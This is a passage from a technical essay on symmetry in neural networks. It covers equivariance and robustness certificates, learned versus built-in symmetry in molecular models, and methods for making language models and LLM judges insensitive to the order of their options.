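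A nonlinear network could do better and keep the symmetry. For example, adding the brightest pixel to the darkest gives 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, wherever the dot is. To bring either result to 0, the attacker would have to change some pixels by 0.5. So invariance alone doesn't make a model fragile. But Singla and colleagues prove, using results about infinitely wide networks, that shift-invariant networks learn a linear boundary in some simple cases, including the two dots. They also report that shift-invariant networks with realistic designs are less robust on real datasets. These results support the narrower claim that a built-in symmetry can lead training to a fragile solution when a sturdier one exists.

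### Robustness proofs that use symmetry

Symmetry can also strengthen a proof of robustness. In 2023, Jan Schuchardt, Yan Scholten and Stephan Günnemann argued that the usual definition of a small change to an input is wrong for tasks with a symmetry. When a molecule is rotated by 180 degrees, an atom 10 units from the axis moves 20 units. This counts as a large change under the usual definition, although the molecule is still the same. They proposed calling two inputs close if one of the task's symmetry transformations brings one near the other.

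An ordinary certificate extends to this wider definition if the model is equivariant. Suppose the certificate guarantees that moving x by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. Let x′ be any input for which some g brings gx′ within ε of x. Then f(gx′) is within δ of f(x). Equivariance gives f(gx′) = g f(x′), so g f(x′) is also within δ of f(x). A certificate for tiny movements of a molecule's atoms therefore also covers those movements combined with any rotation, without further certification.

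The original certificate still needs its own proof, because equivariance does not constrain how the network's outputs differ between orbits. Extending the certificate can also give wrong results if the symmetry does not fit the task. In a digit reader that is invariant to half-turns, a certificate that an image will be read as 6 also covers the same image upside down, so it certifies the wrong answer for a 9. The step from f(gx′) to g f(x′) also requires exact equality. If the program has an equivariance error, the proof has to add a bound on that error to δ, and for a network with aliasing that bound could be too large for the certificate to be useful.

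## If trained networks learn symmetries anyway, what does the guarantee add?

A designer who wants exact symmetry has to accept a restricted architecture, and some leading models have abandoned the restriction. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, placed atoms with a module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts in three dimensions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that its final stage works on raw atom coordinates without any equivariant processing.

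AlphaFold 3 replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module with a stage that receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to predict the true ones. The paper gives two reasons for the change. Removing most of the old module's complexity had reduced accuracy only modestly, and its description of a protein's backbone and side chains was awkward to extend to other molecules. During training, the program also rotates and shifts the molecules at random, so any symmetry comes from this data augmentation.

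AlphaFold 3, which dropped the guarantee, predicts protein complexes more accurately than the earlier version. But its designers changed much else at the same time, so its success shows that a leading model can do without the guarantee, not that dropping it helped.

### What the restriction costs

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) made a more controlled comparison, between an ordinary transformer and a model that was as similar as possible but equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Both models predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects as they fell and collided. Neither had a positional encoding, so both were equivariant to reordering.

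At every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant model had about half the error. For a budget of C operations, the best achievable errors roughly followed

ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

According to these formulas, the ordinary transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations.

In practice the advantage may be much smaller. Two models with the same theoretical number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant model performs many small operations that use graphics chips inefficiently. Data augmentation also removed the equivariant model's advantage on small datasets, provided the ordinary model trained for thousands of passes through the data. Brehmer and colleagues say they can't settle the question in their title. They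 studied one task, and their largest training run used about a millionth of the computation used to train the largest language models of the time.

### How quickly networks learn rotations

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because its symmetry is imperfect. They take the network's predictions for randomly rotated copies of a molecule, undo the rotations, and compare the results with their mean, which is the group average. For squared error,

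total loss = loss of the mean prediction + variance of the predictions around their mean

Suppose the right answer is 10 in both orientations of an input, but the network predicts 12 in one and 14 in the other. The squared errors are 4 and 16, so the average loss is 10. The mean prediction, 13, would have a loss of 9. The remaining 1 is the variance of the two predictions, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 10% of the loss.

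Shen and colleagues applied this to three kinds of model: one that predicts the forces on atoms, one that generates protein backbones, and one that removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. After 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes, imperfect symmetry accounted for 2% of the loss or less. This happened in models with 1 million to 400 million weights, and even with only 500 training molecules. By the end of training, the share was 0.006% for the force model and generally below 5% for the other two, though it was about 6% at the worst stage of protein generation.

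Other tests gave similar results. *Proteina* (2025), which introduced the protein generator, reported that rotating the input changed the generator's predictions by less than half an ångström, about a third of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. In *Two for One* (2023), augmentation alone brought the relative squared error of models of protein forces below one in a million.

Equivariant architectures for three-dimensional rotations can be 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, although better code might close some of that gap. Shen and colleagues argue that an ordinary network may therefore reach a lower loss for the same number of GPU-hours. The same reasoning leads them to favour building in symmetry under reordering, which is normal practice because leaving out a transformer's positional encoding adds no computation. The case against built-in symmetry therefore rests mainly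 on how much computation particular symmetry groups require.

A small share of the loss can also mean a larger inconsistency in the predictions. Because the loss is a squared error, a share of 2% means that predictions for different orientations typically differ from their mean by √0.02, or about 14%, of the typical error. This matters little for accuracy, but it is a problem for anyone who needs the same answer in every orientation.

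### Simulating water with an approximate symmetry

A model can do well on a test set and still go wrong when a simulation uses it millions of times. *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2024) checked this with a model that predicts the energy of water molecules. The model was exactly invariant to shifts and reordering, but it learned rotational invariance from augmented data based on 1,593 snapshots of liquid water.

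The learned symmetry was good enough for both liquid water and ice. In a simulation of 512 molecules of liquid water, averaging the predictions over 36 rotated and mirrored copies made no measurable difference to the water's structure or to how fast its molecules moved. In ice, averaging changed the forces by less than 0.1%.

They also simulated a single molecule in a vacuum, which was very unlike the training data. Its angular momentum should have stayed constant, but its direction slowly turned because the predicted energy depended slightly on the molecule's orientation, which produced a spurious torque. Averaging greatly slowed the turning but didn't stop it, because 36 copies only approximate the infinite group of rotations.

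Langer and colleagues conclude that it may be better to let models learn symmetries, with occasional averaging as a check. But they warn that testing cannot rule out rare inputs on which such a model gives grossly unphysical predictions.

### The argument in 2026

*Hierarchical Hybrid-Coordinate Flow Matching for Accurate and Physically Plausible Apo-to-Holo Protein Generation* (2026) presents a protein generator with built-in equivariance to rotations and shifts. In tests on 150 pairs of structures, five trained copies were numerically consistent under both. The designers excluded reflections because the mirror image of a protein is a biologically different molecule.

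The model in *Ensemble-Conditioned Molecular Design* (2026) learns its symmetry instead of having it built in. It generates a molecule to fit a given shape or a pocket in a protein. A flag indicates whether the two share a frame of reference, and the network learns whether its output should turn when the shape or pocket turns. The equivariance error varied during generation, in different patterns for different parts of the model, and the paper doesn't explain why. A designer who relies on a learned symmetry may have to accept errors that vary for unknown reasons.

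The usual argument for building symmetry into a network is still that it saves data. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it especially for science and engineering, where good three-dimensional data are often scarce and simulations take a lot of computation. Wang's experiments from the same year are consistent with this argument, since augmentation closed most of the accuracy gap but left an equivariance error of several per cent.

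Comparisons of accuracy can mislead, however, if the data have a preferred orientation. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) finds strong preferences in several benchmark datasets and argues that equivariant methods can do worse on them. An ordinary network can use the orientation to make predictions, while an invariant one can't. Whether that counts against the invariant network depends on why the data have a preferred orientation. If somebody merely stored the molecules in a conventional orientation, the ordinary network's advantage could disappear on molecules in other orientations.

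### What further training can take away

A learned symmetry depends on the training that produced it. When Shen and colleagues trained the force model on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its equivariance error fell quickly at first, then rose as training continued. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reports that the noise-removal model was clearly not equivariant when trained without rotated copies. Fine-tuning a model on new data without such copies could therefore weaken a symmetry that earlier tests had confirmed.

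The force model also shows how small the difference between a learned and a built-in symmetry can be in the code. Up to its last layer, it describes each pair of neighbouring atoms by features h that don't change when the molecule rotates. The last layer then multiplies the three coordinates of the arrow e between the atoms by three separate weighted sums of those features, and adds up the results over the neighbours:

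force = Σ (eₓ wₓ·h, e_y w_y·h, e_z w_z·h)

If the three lists of weights wₓ, w_y and w_z are equal, each arrow is rescaled and the force rotates with the molecule. If they differ, the network treats some directions in space differently from others. Training makes the lists nearly equal. A programmer could make them exactly equal by storing one list instead of three, and they would stay equal through further training unless someone changed the code.

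A user who relies on the guarantee therefore has to check which program is running. But checking that the program stores one list is far easier than testing a network in every orientation.

### Measuring a learned symmetry

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, introduced a more precise measure of equivariance error for continuous groups. Let gₜ be a rotation by a small angle t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which

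gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)

changes with t at t = 0. For an equivariant network this expression always equals f(x), so the rate is zero.

For example, f(x, y) = x² + 1.02y² is almost invariant to rotation. A small rotation moves the point (x, y) to about (x − ty, y + tx), which changes f by about 0.04xyt. The Lie derivative is therefore 0.04xy. It is 0.04 at the point (1, 1) but zero at (1, 0), so a test at a single point could miss the asymmetry entirely. Gruver and colleagues average the squared derivative over many images. If it were zero for every possible input, the network would be exactly equivariant to all rotations, since small rotations add up to large ones. An average over a sample of photographs can't establish that. (Nor does the method apply to reordering, which isn't continuous.)

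The derivative also shows which layers cause the error. By the chain rule, each layer contributes its own error multiplied by the effect of the layers after it, and these contributions add up to the network's total error. Much of the total came from the activation functions, the fixed curves applied between layers, which are a source of error that designers often overlook. Applying such a curve to a smooth wave creates finer ripples, and ripples too fine for the pixel grid cause aliasing, just as discarding pixels does.

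Gruver and colleagues then measured the equivariance of 410 image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant, and at the same accuracy convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers. Blurring before discarding pixels made models more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training often had a greater effect. One transformer, pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on rotated digits, misclassified 1.14% of the digits, half the error rate of Cohen and Welling's network. The best equivariant network in the comparison misclassified 0.68%.

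These results are good evidence that training can produce a close approximation to symmetry. They are weaker evidence about exact symmetry, because aliasing had already spoiled the convolutional networks' built-in symmetry. Both kinds of network were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas. The learned symmetry was therefore weakest on unfamiliar inputs, where a user would most want to rely on it. Gruver and colleagues say that explicit constraints remain valuable for tasks that need exact equivariance or have to extend beyond the training data, such as those involving molecules.

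### Finding symmetry in the weights

Measuring a network's outputs doesn't explain how it produces its symmetry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, looked inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on photographs. It had no built-in rotation symmetry, but it had learned curve detectors in ten orientations, each a rotated copy of the others. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one detector, the others responded in turn. The filter of weights leading into one detector was also roughly a rotated version of the filter leading into the next.

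They found other families of units that detected the same thing at different sizes, in different colours or in mirror image. Some families lacked a member, and some didn't correspond to any group. For example, one family detected dogs with long and short snouts, a variation that a designer choosing symmetries in advance would probably not have thought of.

This repetition shortens the explanation of the network. For example, when four early curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, feed four later ones, there are 16 connections to explain. Each has its own table of weights, and the full set is hard to understand. But each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. If the symmetry were exact, researchers would need to study only four connections, one for each difference in angle, because the other 12 would be rotated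 copies. With ten orientations, the number would fall from 100 to 10.

In the real network the copies match only approximately, and Olah and colleagues chose detectors with unusually clean weights for this example. They also trained a network in which they forced half the units to have 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, since they made no effort to tune it, but it learned many of the same kinds of detector. This suggests that the families in InceptionV1 were not just patterns the researchers had read into it.

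### Proofs about a trained network

Researchers can sometimes turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its behaviour. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. A computer can establish this by trying all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, but the number of inputs grows too fast for this to work on larger problems.

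By studying the weights, Gross and colleagues found that attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its size. The largest number therefore gets most of the attention, and the networks copy whichever number gets the most. The networks had positional encodings but learned to ignore them almost entirely. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changed average accuracy.

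That learned indifference to order helps to shorten the proof. Instead of trying every input, the program checks only those with at most three different numbers, assumes the least favourable order for each, and derives a bound that covers the rest. Other proofs use more of the explanation and take less computation, but guarantee less:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
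|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's parts and assume the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule for how attention grows | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. Some weights look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where it combines in the most damaging way. Even when the noise has little effect in practice, its worst possible effect can grow quickly from one part of a network to the next. Gross and colleagues, whose networks had only one layer, regard this as a central obstacle to short proofs.

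*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Grading explanations this way is useful even if nobody can yet prove much about a large model. The paper also lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

Without the positional encoding, the order of the first three numbers would have had no effect on the output, and nobody would have needed to study the weights to know this. (The fourth number is special because the network gives its answer at that position.) This symmetry would reduce the number of cases to try from 16,777,216 to 2,928,640, a much smaller reduction than the learned structure provided, and would not by itself prove anything about accuracy. The proofs of Gross and colleagues do cover accuracy, but only for the weights they checked.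 After any further training, somebody has to run the calculation again and may find that the explanation no longer fits.

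## Can a language model be made indifferent to the order of its inputs?

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, whether a set made up of hearts, clubs and spades contained "East". It answered correctly, but got the answer wrong when they listed the suits as hearts, spades and clubs. Across more than 60 million such questions, seven models averaged 98.6% accuracy. But the share of questions on which a model's answer depended on the order was much higher than the share of wrong answers.

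Order sensitivity matters most when a model compares things. Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and the order of the answers shouldn't affect which one it prefers. If the judge names its choice by position, its verdict should be equivariant, so that swapping the answers changes "first" to "second". In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the answer it read first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Scoring one answer at a time doesn't avoid order sensitivity either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria.

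*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about a model that compares candidates or summarises medical papers for a doctor. If shuffling the papers changes the summary, the doctor has little reason to trust it.

Software also acts on such choices without a person checking them. Decision models are language models adapted to pick quickly from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message or choose an agent's next tool. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on difficult knowledge questions. It compared each model's average accuracy with its worst-order accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order tried. Worst-order accuracy was lower than average accuracy by 13.5% to 64.2% in relative terms, depending on the model.

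The loss for OpenAI's decision service rose from 2.2% with 4 options to 55.8% with 151. Part of this rise comes from the test, which tried as many orders as there were options. But *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a single shuffle changed 4.7% of one commercial model's answers and 7.6% of another's. Asking the identical question again changed only 1.3% and 0.7%.

### Why deleting the positions is not enough

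Deleting the positional encoding does not make most language models indifferent to the order of their inputs. Attention alone is equivariant to reordering, but most language models also use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The number of tokens it can attend to therefore reveals its position.

Suppose a text begins with a special start token that carries the number 1, while every other token carries 0. If each token averages the numbers carried by itself and the tokens before it, the start token gets 1, the next gets 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, so each token's average identifies its position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer of such a model can recover every token's position without positional encodings, and that later layers can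 then use the distances between tokens.

Language models without positional encodings can still represent token positions. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that researchers could read approximate positions from the hidden layers of such models after training, and conjectures that the models count visible tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found traces of position even in untrained models with random weights.

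Deleting the causal mask as well makes the model exactly invariant, but to far too many reorderings. It becomes a bag-of-words model, which receives the words of the prompt with no information about their order. It can't distinguish a person who finds Paris great and London awful from one who finds Paris awful and London great, because both descriptions contain the same words.

The model needs the order of the words within each option but not the order of the options. One way to provide this is to number the words of every option from the same starting position. This alone doesn't solve the problem of the two travellers. Together, "Paris is great" and "London is awful" have the same words in the same positions as "Paris is awful" and "London is great". As Egressy and Stühmer point out, a model in which every word draws on every other therefore can't match each adjective to its city. Adding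 a mask solves this by stopping the words of one option from drawing on the words of another, so that "great" can draw on "Paris" but not on "London".

### Shared positions and a mask between the options

Set-Based Prompting, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' version of this design, changes the position numbers and the attention mask but none of the weights, so it can be used with a model that is already trained. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM uses a different mask and needs further training.

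Take the question "Bigger?" with the options "New York" and "Los Angeles", followed by "Answer:". If each word is one token, the positions are:

| | Bigger? | New | York | Los | Angeles | Answer: |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Set-LLM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the prompt lists Los Angeles first, an ordinary model gives "Los" position 2 instead of 4. Set-Based Prompting and Set-LLM give each token the same position in either order. For the text after the options, Set-Based Prompting continues numbering from the end of the longest option, while Set-LLM continues from the total number of tokens so far, and neither number depends on the order of the options.

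In the attention mask for Set-Based Prompting below, a 1 means that the token in that row can attend to the token in that column.

| | Bigger? | New | York | Los | Angeles | Answer: |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| York | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Los | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Angeles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer: | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

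Set-LLM's mask has a 1 everywhere except in the eight cells that pair a token from one option with a token from the other, so the question can attend to the options and the options can attend to the question. An ordinary causal mask would have 1s where "Los" and "Angeles" attend to "New" and "York".

The proof has the same form as the one for tied layers. Let X be the table of token representations, with one row per token, and let P be the matrix that swaps the two options. An attention layer computes AXW, where A holds the share that each token takes from each of the others and W is a matrix of weights.

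1. Each token keeps its content and its position number when the options swap, so X becomes PX.
2. The relevance score for two tokens depends only on their representations, so the table of scores Z becomes PZPᵀ.
3. Whether one token may draw on another depends on which option each belongs to and, in Set-Based Prompting, on their position numbers. The swap changes neither, so the mask M becomes PMPᵀ.
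4. The shares follow from the scores and the mask, so A becomes PAPᵀ.

The layer's new output is therefore

(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

because PᵀP leaves everything in place. The layer is equivariant, and so is the whole stack, because the transformer's other operations treat each token separately. The swap doesn't move "Answer:", so the output there, from which the model produces its reply, stays the same. This holds for any weights, given arithmetic precise enough that rounding doesn't matter.

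With an ordinary causal mask, step 3 fails. "Los" may draw on "New" when New York comes first, but not when Los Angeles does.

### Using the method without training

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, they ran each ordinary model with the options in their usual order and then in reverse. This gave each model a range of scores, from the number of questions it got right both times to the number it got right at least once. With Set-Based Prompting, every model except the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 scored within its range.

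They also ran some of the models on MMLU with all 24 orders of the four options. Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as the middle half of the orders for the Llama 2 models, but about as badly as the worst order for Llama 3. Changing only the mask reduced the models' sensitivity to order much more than changing only the positions.

Newer models can lose far more accuracy. When Teng and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B without further training, the models scored only 50.9% and 48.1% on five benchmarks. With ordinary prompting, and again without further training, they scored 66.2% and 75.9%, though on a separate set of validation questions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, and that instruction tuning makes the problem worse.

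But Liu and colleagues had much better results with tree attention, which also gives the options the same starting position and masks them from one another. They applied it to a 1.7-billion-weight model that they had trained on 891,107 examples of choosing among options. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, from 67.9% to 66.8%, and the model's choices no longer depended on the order of the options. The extensive training on the same kind of task may explain why the drop was so small.

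The method may also suit longer texts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B an encyclopedia article of 6,018 tokens, more than it could normally handle. The model produced garbled text when it read the article in the usual way and a coherent summary when it read the sections in parallel, because the shared numbering kept the positions within the range used in training. This was a single example, and it also shows a danger, because the method ignores the order that an article's sections usually have.

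### Results after training

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights on four multiple-choice datasets. For one of the smallest, Gemma 2B, they also tested each step of the design separately. The table gives its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options:

| Version of Gemma 2B | Average over orders (%) | Right in every order (%) |
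|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Without positional encoding | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Without positional encoding or causal mask (bag of words) | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Shared positions, no mask between options | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Shared positions and mask between options (Set-LLM) | 57.8 | 57.8 |

Guessing would give about 25% accuracy, so the bag-of-words model had learned very little. Deleting only the positional encoding also gave low accuracy, and the answers still depended on the order.

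They then gave every model some additional training on about 10,000 general instructions before the fine-tuning. The results on ARC-Challenge were:

| Model | Ordinary, average (%) | Ordinary, every order (%) | Majority vote (%) | Set-LLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
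| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Over all four datasets, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and its worst-order accuracy in all 20. Part of the gain on ARC-Challenge came from the additional training rather than from order invariance. On Gemma 2B, that training raised Set-LLM's accuracy by more than seven points and the ordinary model's by only one. This extra training seems fair, because the new mask changes how every layer works and the model has to adapt to it.

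It is less clear how well this training carries over to new tasks. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other three, and Set-LLM did best in 10 of 12 cases. Teng and colleagues rebuilt Set-LLM from its description and trained it on 9,100 questions. On a benchmark outside the training data, it scored 68.7% with Gemma 4 12B and 65.5% with Qwen3-8B, while ordinary prompting with the same training scored 84.9% and 77.9%. Teng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Set-LLM letting tokens draw on later ones, which a model trained to read from left to right has never done. Set-Based Prompting and tree attention still process each option from left to right.

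### Voting over every order

The majority vote in the table is found by running an ordinary model on every order of the options and taking its most frequent answer. This is group averaging with a vote in place of a mean. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works with a model available only through a company's website. On ARC-Challenge, majority voting did better than Set-LLM for the three largest models.

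Like other group averages, voting has the disadvantage of requiring many runs. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge took 8,621 seconds with voting over 24 orders, instead of 358. Egressy and Stühmer also break ties at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions when two options tie.

Voting across input orders provides some information that an invariant model can't. Egressy and Stühmer found that answers with more votes were generally more likely to be right, so disagreement between orders is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. An invariant model gives the same answer in every order, however unreliable that answer is, so the warning has to come from something else, such as the model's stated probabilities.

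Liu and colleagues compared cheaper remedies, all starting from the same small decision model. The figures are averages over seven datasets, and the loss is the gap in percentage points between average and worst-order accuracy:

| Remedy | Average accuracy (%) | Loss in the worst order | Cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1 run |
| Correct for a general preference for certain positions | 67.9 | 12.5 | 1 run |
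| Train on two random orders of each question | 68.6 | 9.8 | 1 run |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8 runs |
| Score options singly, then average over rotations of a shortlist | 68.5 | 0 | 14 to 32 times as many tokens |
| Process each option without sight of the question | 60.5 | 0 | 1 run |
| Tree attention, no further training | 66.8 | 0 | 1 run |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9 | 0 | 1 run |

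Correcting for position did not help, which suggests that these models' preferences vary from question to question rather than always favouring, say, the first option. Training on shuffled options, a form of data augmentation, helped only a little. Teng and colleagues found much the same with larger models, in which a single shuffle still changed about 6% of answers after three rounds of such training.

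In principle, a model might learn to put the options into a standard order itself. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a left-to-right transformer made only of attention layers can't learn to undo a given reordering, though real language models also have other kinds of layers.

A programmer can instead sort the options into a standard order before giving them to the model. This canonicalisation gives exact invariance, but the choice of standard order is arbitrary. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of from A to Z, 7% to 9% of the answers changed, although accuracy stayed the same. The model is still biased towards certain positions, but after sorting the bias always favours the same options. *IJev* (2026) combines sorting with repeated rounds of averaging over rotations, which takes several times as many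 runs as averaging over the rotations once.

### What somebody has to mark

The guarantee covers only the parts of a prompt that someone has marked as a set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues use three special markers, for the start of the set, the start of each new item and the end of the set. If a user marks the steps of a recipe as a set by mistake, the model can't tell which step comes first unless the wording shows it. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which works with prompts that mix images and text, divides a prompt into a fixed beginning, a group of exchangeable units and a fixed end. It reorders the units only on the explicit condition that the right answer stays the same.

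The wording of the options can also reveal their order. If a program labels the options A, B and C according to their place in the list, reordering them changes their text, and the theorem no longer applies. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that restoring numbers improved accuracy, probably because the models had seen so many numbered questions in training, but removed the guarantee. Egressy and Stühmer had to delete the numbers from one of their datasets for the same reason. An option such as "both of the above" causes a similar problem, since its meaning depends on its position.

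Leaving out the labels isn't enough to make a model indifferent to the order of the options. When Teng and colleagues tested ordinary models, moving the options while each kept its own letter changed 12.0% of Gemma's answers and 22.7% of Qwen's. Changing the letters while the options stayed in place changed 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's.

The mask also limits how a model can compare the options. In Set-Based Prompting, the model processes the tokens of "Los Angeles" without any information about New York, and only the tokens after the list can use information about both. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that this makes the model's representation of each option less nuanced. In Set-LLM, the options can influence one another indirectly, because information passes from all the options to the question in one layer and from the question back to each option in the next.

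### When the list itself changes

An order-invariant model can still change its choice between two options when somebody adds a third. Teng and colleagues added one irrelevant option to each question, choosing the most disruptive of ten candidates. With Set-LLM, Gemma switched from one original option to another on 11% of questions, and Qwen did so on 16%. Adding an option stating that another option was correct had a larger effect with Set-Based Prompting, misleading Gemma on 55% of questions and Qwen on 31%.

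Their own design, Prism-1, rules this out by never letting any token see more than one option. It also uses shared positions and a mask, but it has no "Answer:" token that reads the whole list. Instead, the model judges at the end of each option whether that option is correct, and the option's score is

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A fixed formula then gives each option a probability proportional to eˢ. If two options score 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding an option that scores 0 changes these to 67% and 24%, with 9% for the new option. The ratio between the original two is still e, about 2.7, so a new option can become the most probable without changing how the others rank against each other. Teng and colleagues show that any rule with both properties, indifference to order and fixed relative odds, must have this form. The result follows from a theorem that the psychologist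 R. Duncan Luce published in 1959.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applies a related idea to recommendations. Its model gives each product a score that doesn't depend on the product's position in the list, so the scores are equivariant and reordering the list doesn't change the final ranking.

After training, Prism-1 scored 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for ordinary prompting with the same training. But on the benchmark missing from the training data, it was about four points behind with both models. Teng and colleagues found that letting the options exchange information again didn't improve accuracy beyond random variation, but most of their tasks involved options that one can judge separately, such as the topic of a message. They acknowledge that the design suits "none of the above" and "odd one out" questions less well, because the right answer depends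 on the other options.

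## Can equal treatment of people be built in as a symmetry?

To build equal treatment of men and women into a language model, a designer must first decide what it means to exchange the two in a text. The simplest answer is to swap words, such as "he" with "she" and "king" with "queen". Swapping twice restores the original text, so the swap and changing nothing together form a group of two transformations. Researchers have also built word swaps into networks for a problem unrelated to fairness.

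### Swapping words in commands

SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, requires a network to translate simple English commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) explains that in the "add jump" version, the training examples contain "jump" only by itself. The test examples then combine it with words such as "twice", which appeared in training only with other verbs. A person who knows "jump" and "run twice" can easily understand "jump twice".

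Jonathan Gordon and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020) that this ability is a form of equivariance. Let g swap "jump" with "run" in the command and JUMP with RUN in the actions. If a network f is equivariant and has learned "run twice", then

f(jump twice) = f(g(run twice)) = g f(run twice) = g(RUN RUN) = JUMP JUMP

The table shows how this worked for LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one word at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. The "around right" test is similar, with "left" and "right" in place of the verbs. The figures come from Basu and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Equi-Tuning*, and their 2023 follow-up, which added the two rows that involve no further training.

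| Network | "Add jump" (% correct) | "Around right" (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Swap built in from the start | 98.3 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary LSTM, averaged over the swap, no further training | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary LSTM, keeping the more confident of the two versions, no further training | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, averaged over the swap, then trained further | 97.9 | 95.7 |

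The ordinary LSTM scored about 99% on new commands of the kinds it had trained on, so it had learned the task and failed only on the unfamiliar combinations. Plain averaging again did poorly without further training.

The designers gave the network the crucial fact that "jump" and "run" are interchangeable. This is true in SCAN, where all verbs play the same role, and *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) extended the symmetry from four verbs to eight. In ordinary English, people run companies and jump queues, so swapping the two verbs would often produce nonsense.

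### A definition of fairness for generated text

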